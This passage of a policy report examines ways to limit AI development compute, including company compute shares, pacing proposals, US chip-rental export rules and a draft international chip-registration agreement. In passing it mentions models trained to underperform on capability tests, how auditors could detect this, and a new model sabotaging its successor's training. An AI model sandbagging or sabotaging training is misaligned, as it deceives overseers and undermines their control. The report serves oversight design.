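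The best-documented example is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending at $2 billion and all research and development (R&D) compute at about $5 billion. It separately estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models, which Denain and Wu report as about $500 million. On these figures, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending, inference took about 26%, and the remaining two-thirds went to experiments, data generation and other research.

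The figure for final runs is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. But even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

In March 2026 Denain and Wu extended the comparison to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The final run's share of the actual calculations is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, as jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. If experiments used the chips half as intensively as final runs, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending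 would be about 18% of its FLOP.

Newer figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from the rest.

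Internal use of coding agents is growing quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values researchers' use of these agents at the prices customers would pay. A threshold on training runs doesn't count this compute unless the agents' output goes into a model's training data.

If a rule measures only single training runs, a company's compute use can appear to fall while its research expands. GPT-5's smaller final run would have shown up as a decline, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

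In a well-known case, many commentators mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of developing a frontier model. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Its report said that this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

### How experiments lead to progress

These shares would matter little if experiments contributed little to capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the connection. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

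Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. A measures algorithm quality, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how quickly A improves. More experiments speed up this improvement, to a degree set by λ, and a higher β means new ideas become harder to find as the field advances.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of total R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

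Under the model, a ceiling on single runs would not stop the gains from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that these multiply the value of training compute by about 3.5 each year, though their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. If a government froze final runs at their present size, and they would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, then at the central estimate algorithms alone would keep time horizons growing at nearly half their former rate. This assumes that experiments would keep expanding.

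Whitfill and colleagues then forecast the effect of slower compute growth. They compared OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the 2018–2025 trend. Under OpenAI's projection, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period.

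The dates are outdated because they are based on a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months, and METR's January 2026 update found much faster growth since 2024. The assumption that progress is proportional to compute matters more here, and the evidence for it is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, flattening somewhat at the top. Allowing for that flattening lengthened the projected delays, from two years to seven for agents capable of week-long tasks.

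The model's main assumption is that compute is the bottleneck in research. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without more chips. With human researchers added to the equations, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. The paper also does not test a legal limit. The slowdown it models comes from a company's spending plan, and a company facing a cap would work harder to get more from each experiment.

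### Four ways to slow development

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development without stopping all use of AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, sets out four options for pacing within the United States. The group, which also produced the AI 2027 scenario, calls the options tentative.

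| Option | What the rule would measure | Who would check | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Whether all compute serves outside customers | Auditors or officials | Generating training data before the pause |
| Compute floors | Shares of compute for customers and for published safety research | Auditors inside the company; the public for safety work | Presenting capability research as safety research |
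| Limit on models used for AI R&D | Each model's age or test scores, and what staff use it for | Auditors who can see the models' activity | Disguising AI research as other work |
| Risk cap | Estimated chance of catastrophe from the company's operations | Several outside risk assessors | Putting pressure on the assessors |

The simplest limit is a pause. A company could use its chips only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Staff could still find more efficient ways to run models, but they couldn't train new ones. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap while the government prepares something less drastic.

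The second option would set minimum shares of a company's compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for all work on capability. Customers could help a company evade the customer minimum by generating training data for it, so the company would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what its customers send. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the allocations. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

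For the safety floor, auditors would mainly check that the company published the results and most of the code from that share of its compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve capability would therefore pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety floor of about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the floor once the arrangement worked.

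Officials would also measure the capability of the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors if progress was too fast or too slow. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. A company might train its models to do badly on such tests, but auditors could check for this by training the models further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared.

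The third option would restrict which models companies can use for research without limiting the amount of compute. Under a capability cap, only models below a set score could conduct or assist AI R&D. The AI Futures Project prefers a simpler rule that would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public might then have access to a model before its developer could use it for research, and a newly trained model would have no early opportunity to sabotage the training of its successor. Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI R&D, and exceptions for testing and safety work would make that harder.

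The last option would limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best regime if governments could run it well, because it would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for moving slowly. But it depends on assessors' judgement, so a government could more easily use it to punish a company it disliked.

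The compute floors would be severe. Anthropic's accounts show that training, research and internal use take up 66% of its compute, and cutting that share to 5% would reduce the compute for those uses about thirteenfold. But the 5% would be a share of a growing total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If spending kept growing 4x per year, 5% of the total would match the old 66% in about 22 months.

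In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would then return to its former pace, with a delay of about 22 months. An absolute cap, which the AI Futures Project lists as a possible variant, would keep slowing development as the company added chips.

The floors would also add more of the extra time at lower levels of capability, where the AI Futures Project thinks it is less valuable. The age rule would add more of it at higher levels, because the rule slows research more as AI systems do more of the work. People who doubt that automation will speed up research would have less reason to object to the age rule, since they would expect to lose little from it.

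### Moving resources when research becomes dangerous

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, proposes that policymakers identify the specific kinds of automated AI R&D that are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that activity. They could instead go to inference and new applications, to making models safer, or to strengthening society's defences against attacks and accidents.

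Under this plan, nothing slows until a company passes a threshold, and even then AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP hopes this condition will help people who disagree about automation to compromise. Those who expect no dangerous acceleration can accept a threshold they think nobody will reach.

IFP's plan sets no thresholds. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to develop guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would cover which levels of risk are unacceptable, what human oversight automated research needs, and how to divide resources between capability and safety work. IFP doesn't think current automation justifies reallocating resources, and it doesn't ask companies to commit themselves in advance.

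The AI Futures Project's floors would require less judgement about which research is dangerous, but they would also restrict harmless research. IFP's thresholds would restrict less research, but someone would have to recognise a dangerous research programme soon after it began. A company running thousands of agents might cross a threshold and make considerable progress before officials agreed that it had crossed it.

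### Monitoring the total

A government could monitor development compute without limiting it. IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish how they divide compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other R&D and commercial inference. It would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. The AI Futures Project suggests the government could test ways of verifying compute allocations before enforcing any, though it would prefer that the government test the limits themselves.

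Financial accounts already provide some of this information. Anthropic's filing gives the cost of serving paying customers because investors want to know whether the product makes money. It lists free use of its Claude models separately, which Tom's Hardware estimates at up to $640 million for the half-year. But accountants classify a company's expenses rather than its calculations. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports R&D expenses of $19.18 billion for that year, about twice the $9 billion that Epoch AI gives for projected R&D compute. The R&D expenses include costs other than compute, so a regulator couldn't use them to enforce a compute limit.

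A regulator who only wanted to follow trends could tolerate such gaps, since rough figures would be enough to show that R&D had risen from about half of Anthropic's compute to two-thirds, or that internal agents were using far more compute than before. But to enforce a 70% floor, an auditor would need to distinguish 69% from 71% and trace how shared chips were used through the year.

### What happens to the freed chips

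Most chips freed by a cap would probably go to serving customers. Anthropic says in its filing that demand exceeds its available compute and that it runs all workloads on a single pool of chips, so it could move capacity quickly. Under a 70% floor, it would have had about 2.6 times as much compute for customers in the first half of 2026 as it actually did.

Those customers could pay for a lot of later training. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in that half-year and kept 66% of it, about $10.8 billion, after the costs of serving, partner fees and marketing. That is well above the $5.9 billion or more that it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Serving more customers might force it to lower prices, but its margin is large enough to absorb some reduction.

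OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on inference compute. The remaining $2 billion would not have covered its R&D compute for those months, even before salaries. Investors paid for much of its development, and a limit that made research less promising could discourage them. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company plans to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. Requiring at least 70% to go to inference would roughly reverse those proportions.

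While a 5% limit on capability research was in force, each additional dollar spent on compute would add only five cents to capability research. The greater danger is that when the limit ended, a company that had meanwhile bought chips to serve customers could immediately use a much larger fleet for training. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for long international agreements, since it expects domestic limits to be fairly short-lived. Companies could also prepare by collecting training data before a limit took effect.

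A company under a cap might give up some of its chips altogether. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity, so it would have a reason to keep using those chips. But it can cancel its agreement with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. A cloud provider could then rent the chips to a developer that the cap didn't cover. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are many other possible customers. A cap on a few named companies would need rules for subsidiaries, contractors and new firms founded by their former staff.

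### Separating safety from capability research

A safety floor, which requires companies to reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety research, works only if they use that compute for safety. The AI Futures Project expects most research to serve both safety and capabilities. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably could prevent accidents and also make the model a better research assistant. The company will also always understand its own experiments better than the regulator does.

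Publication weakens the incentive to cheat but doesn't settle how to classify the work. It may also make the research less useful, because a company that has to publish its code may protect its secrets by running safety experiments on older systems, when the newest ones most need study. The AI Futures Project instead suggests keeping the work private and having auditors estimate how much it would help the company's frontier models.

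The effect of the limit depends heavily on how much safety research also advances capability. In modelling the 70% and 25% floors, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research contributes as much to capability as another 5% of the company's compute would. That is equivalent to a fifth of the safety budget going to capability research, and it doubles the effective capability budget from 5% to 10%. If the share were half, the effective capability budwould be 17.5%, three and a half times the nominal limit.

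The customer floor has a similar weakness. An outside customer might use the model to do AI research, and the provider would count that as ordinary inference. The ban on buying AI-generated data blocks one way for the results to reach the developer, but the customer could still publish its findings or develop a competing model.

### Competitors abroad

If American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy, so the common objection that China would continue at full speed while American companies waited is doubtful. Chinese developers distill American models, learn from American work which methods are effective, steal secrets, and buy training materials after prices have fallen. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow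 American work.

ChinaTalk, relying partly on an IFP estimate, reports that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it.

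By the same estimate, how much of their lead American developers would lose depends on the size of the cut. If a sixteenfold compute advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Halving their research compute would therefore shorten their lead by about three months. A thirteenfold cut, like the one the AI Futures Project's floors would have imposed on Anthropic, would shorten it by about a year. That is nearly the whole advantage that compute provides, though Chinese developers would also gain less from following American ones.

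The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that the current American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely. It therefore expects domestic limits to gain about a year at most, and would want the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also argues that racing ahead is of little use if Chinese spies can steal the models, and that a slower company would have time to improve its security.

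These estimates would change if American companies prevented distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. Preventing distillation would widen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

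ChinaTalk is more optimistic about a different policy, where companies keep developing models but delay their release for testing. Six more months of delay would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap might then stay the same or widen, but capability inside American companies would keep growing, and limiting development compute is meant to slow that growth.

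### Antitrust law and legal authority

Companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for a government. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow development alone, because a slowdown is useful only if the whole industry takes part. But an agreement among competitors carries a legal risk that a company's own decision, such as the pauses some developers made in 2026, does not.

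Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat a promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. If the court considered the promise a "naked" restraint, with no purpose except to limit competition, it would condemn the promise without weighing any benefits. If the promise were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. The firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a naked restraint.

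Holland & Knight contrasts two forms of agreement, a collective promise to slow capability development and a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second would be easier to defend under antitrust law, but it would not limit anyone's development compute. Existing antitrust exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in his September 2026 essay calling for pacing that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

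Companies would not need such an agreement if the government issued a mandate, but the government would need the authority to do so. The AI Futures Project believes the United States could require pacing now with little preparation. It concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that an agency that can compel audits may require a new law. IFP also thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible through the threat of legal action, but it asks Congress for more limited measures, such as transparency about risk management and protection for whistleblowers.

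The obvious precedent for executive action, President Biden's order, is weak. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report on their training runs. Ordering a company to devote 70% of its chips to customers would be a far greater intervention, and the company would have strong reasons to challenge the order in court. A year-long case could last as long as the American lead that was supposed to let the US pause without falling behind.

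## The case for regulating data centres and chips

A regulator who limits the number of chips doesn't need to know what they are computing, whereas an auditor enforcing a limit on development compute has to tell research from customer service. Ten thousand chips can perform only so many calculations in a month, whether a company uses them to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. A limit on chips also covers uses that nobody has invented yet. If developers found a way to improve models that didn't legally count as training, a training threshold wouldn't cover it, but a limit on chips would still constrain it because the new method would need chips too.

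Hardware is also the easiest part of AI development to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. New chips are easy to count at the factory because most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory.

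This argument has led to very different rules and proposals. The United States restricts the rental of advanced chips abroad by companies from China and other embargoed countries. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement that would register most AI chips and police their use. Some American politicians want to stop the construction of data centres.

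### The American rule on rented chips

After the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. An American rule from October 2023 forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention rental.

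In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule on rented compute (RIN 0694-AK50). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

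The rule doesn't ban rental outright, but anyone who supplies advanced chips or servers needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran.

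Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead. This know-your-customer (KYC) duty is meant to make chip sellers find out who will rent their chips.

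The duties continue after the sale. For example, a data centre that bought chips to serve European customers and later rented them to a Chinese company would need its own licence if the rental exceeded the limit. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

An operator could try to stay below the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several sites. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of data centres that share workloads and copy data over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might treat the sites as one, and whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could still rent from unconnected sites, but training one large model across them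 would be harder because chips in a training run constantly exchange results.

Parts of the rule do depend on what the chips compute. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a supplier also needs a licence when someone uses the rented compute to train or supply models for the listed companies. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show each user, but a company that relies on the exemption has to notify BIS.

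The exemption could be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest data centres serving Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one short-video company. ChinaTalk believes the customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Recommending videos is a large part of such a company's business, but the same chips can be used to train a language model. BIS would have to verify that they never are, and a rule on hardware was supposed to make that kind of check unnecessary.

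The rule also includes some monitoring. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. For the first five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States need no licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the buyer, destination, chip type, quantity and TPP. These reports will give the government a partial register of American companies' chips in those countries without limiting how many they can have.

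### What the limit allows

The conversion from TPP to training compute starts with the H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The limit therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

At full speed, these chips perform 758 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, they would need

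10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 385 days.

A cluster at the limit would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in California's law. A Chinese company that stays under the limit at one foreign data centre can't train a frontier model there in any reasonable time, but it can still do a lot of useful work. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same cluster could perform in about 116 days.

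The result also depends on numerical precision. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays almost the same because each number has half as many bits. If the company trained in 8-bit precision at the same utilisation, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 193 days without exceeding the export limit.

Because the limit applies to hardware, it covers inference too. At 20% utilisation, 758 H100s running a model with 200 billion active parameters could produce about 32 billion tokens a day. That is enough for a sizeable commercial service but well short of the 100 billion words (more than 100 billion tokens) a day that Sam Altman reported for OpenAI in February 2024. A Chinese developer that wanted to serve a larger market from one foreign data centre would need a licensed supplier, even if it had trained its model at home on Chinese chips.

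### How much China would lose

In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented compute abroad made up about a fifth of China's total supply. The share rises to a third among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which ChinaTalk considers large enough for frontier training. That is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative. In April it had put the share of total supply at more than a third, so the estimates are sensitive to the model behind them.

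About 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three data centres in Johor. Officials therefore have few buildings to watch, if Epoch AI's data includes most of the important ones. Chinese demand was still growing. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips, a later Nvidia model, in their own data centres in South-East Asia. BIS returned the applications without a decision, but approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies had abroad.

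ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays China's frontier compute from reaching a given level. By the end of 2028, the delay is a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, so stopping half of that compute would delay China by five or six months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter because Chinese developers can distil or steal American models, though they would still need compute to run the resulting models on a large scale.

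The rule's effect is hard to predict. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will judge each one separately, without published criteria. Chinese firms also get capacity through intermediaries. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of one company, Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. ChinaTalk points out that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor could try to rent some there instead.

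The government seems divided over the rule. In announcing it, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. The Commerce Department still has to enforce the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will do so firmly.

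Companies may also challenge the rule in court. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since the 2023 rule. But it had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which implied that existing law did not give it that authority. If a court ruled against BIS, the government would need Congress to pass such a bill.

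### Registering chips and limiting runs

The American rule is meant to keep Chinese companies behind American ones, and it lets American companies use as many chips as they can buy. Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They believe superintelligence built before then could cause human extinction, and that a halt might have to last decades. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto.

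The draft's chip rules would apply to any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would then submit a register of every chip's location, type and, where possible, serial number, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

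Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory until they are installed. The coalition could limit annual chip production so that no country built up enough capacity to leave the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model.

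The rules on training would depend on the size of the run. Anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to give inspectors access to the code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

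A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are openly available, so governments can't recall them, but governments could prevent developers from making large changes to them.

The agreement needs limits on both chips and runs because each covers cases the other misses. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach some of the thresholds at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, and how easy Scher and colleagues think the clusters would be to find.

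| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Ease of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft) | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | Probably difficult |
| 758 (limit in the US rental rule) | 9 hours | 39 days | 385 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Easy |

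If the agreement limited only training runs, a developer could hide 758 chips and break the ban in under six weeks. With at most 16 chips outside the monitored facilities, the same run would take years. Scher and colleagues make less cautious assumptions (8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation) and still estimate that the run would take two years.

A chip register alone wouldn't be enough either, because a declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a working day, and monthly inspections would come too late. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-runs of a sample of the declared jobs. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips to make training harder than inference. If they still couldn't confirm that the chips were doing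 permitted work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

So the full agreement depends on knowing what chips compute, including whether inspectors can tell inference from training. Only the limit on unmonitored clusters doesn't depend on this. Scher and colleagues think chips with built-in monitoring could eventually make physical concentration unnecessary, but they cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

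Enforcing the 16-chip limit would also be difficult. Satellites and power records can do little to reveal a cluster that fits in a small room, so governments would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians. Governments could instead begin with the largest data centres and include smaller ones as inspectors improve. Scher and colleagues compare this to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except those underground, which were hard to detect. They warn that a gradual start would give states more time to hide chips.

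Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, about 5 chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and about 2 could do it after two. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. Their proposal, the most detailed one for regulating hardware, would therefore also restrict research into more capable general AI. They expect this to be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

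### Stopping construction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a simpler limit in March 2026. Their bill would impose a moratorium on building data centres, with conditions for lifting it. Officials could enforce the moratorium through permits and site visits, without having to trace chips or inspect calculations.

A construction ban limits growth but leaves existing data centres running. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States by the end of 2026. Companies could also increase their compute without new buildings, because AI chips typically last only a few years and their replacements are usually faster. If new chips performed twice as many calculations for the same electricity, refitting a data centre with them would double its compute. To prevent this, a moratorium would have to restrict new chips as well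 as construction.

Companies could also build abroad. The rental rule would do little to stop them, because its licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries exempts most buyers with American headquarters. A national moratorium without matching export limits could therefore move American compute to places where American officials have less access to it.

Local limits are even easier to avoid, because a company that can't build in one county can apply in the next. Several passed in November 2026, and they can protect residents from a data centre's effects on electricity and other local services. They may also delay individual projects and raise their cost, but they would reduce the total amount built only if enough places adopted them.

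The effect of a conditional ban also depends on what would end it. If the condition were about electricity prices, companies could resume building as soon as they paid for their own power, however dangerous their models had become. A ban conditional on AI safety would last until someone judged the models safe, which would require testing the models as well as inspecting building sites.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill on superintelligence, which targets advanced AI rather than buildings. This approach could spare a data centre that only streams films or runs ordinary business software, but the law has to define the AI it pauses.

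Scher and colleagues' draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system has that capability, or reliably predict it before training. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would enforce those limits, which are set in FLOP, and the definition would mainly explain why they exist.

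### Harmless uses and existing chips

The main objection to limiting capacity is that it restricts harmless and dangerous uses alike. A hospital analysing scans and a company automating AI research would compete for the same limited supply of chips. The company might well outbid the hospital, because investors would pay a great deal for a lead in AI. A shortage could raise the price of ordinary services while leaving frontier research almost unaffected.

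Existing chips make the problem worse. If a moratorium had frozen Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, the company could still have moved the chips that served customers to research and increased its research compute by about 40%. It would have lost revenue, but a company that expected a decisive breakthrough might accept the loss.

Supporters of a capacity limit can reply that such a shift can happen only once, because a company that has moved all its chips to research can't add more. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms would then keep improving, but more and more slowly. The model's main assumption is that compute is the bottleneck in research. If that is wrong, a freeze on construction would have much less effect.

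Scher and colleagues propose instead to monitor existing chips as well as new ones. They disagree with people who say this isn't worth the trouble because chip production is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small share of the total. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. A hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model would remain dangerous even if the world later built a hundred times as many chips. They also reject voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

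The draft would protect harmless uses by letting companies continue to run existing models and by making exceptions for specialised systems. This makes the limit fairer, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made regulating hardware attractive, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing to enforce an exception. A government that wants to avoid such inspections has to accept a limit that also affects harmless uses.

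Leaving the chips in place is also risky, because a country that abandoned the agreement could start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain might delay such an attempt by a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips because running current models is useful, and they rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to deter countries from making the attempt.

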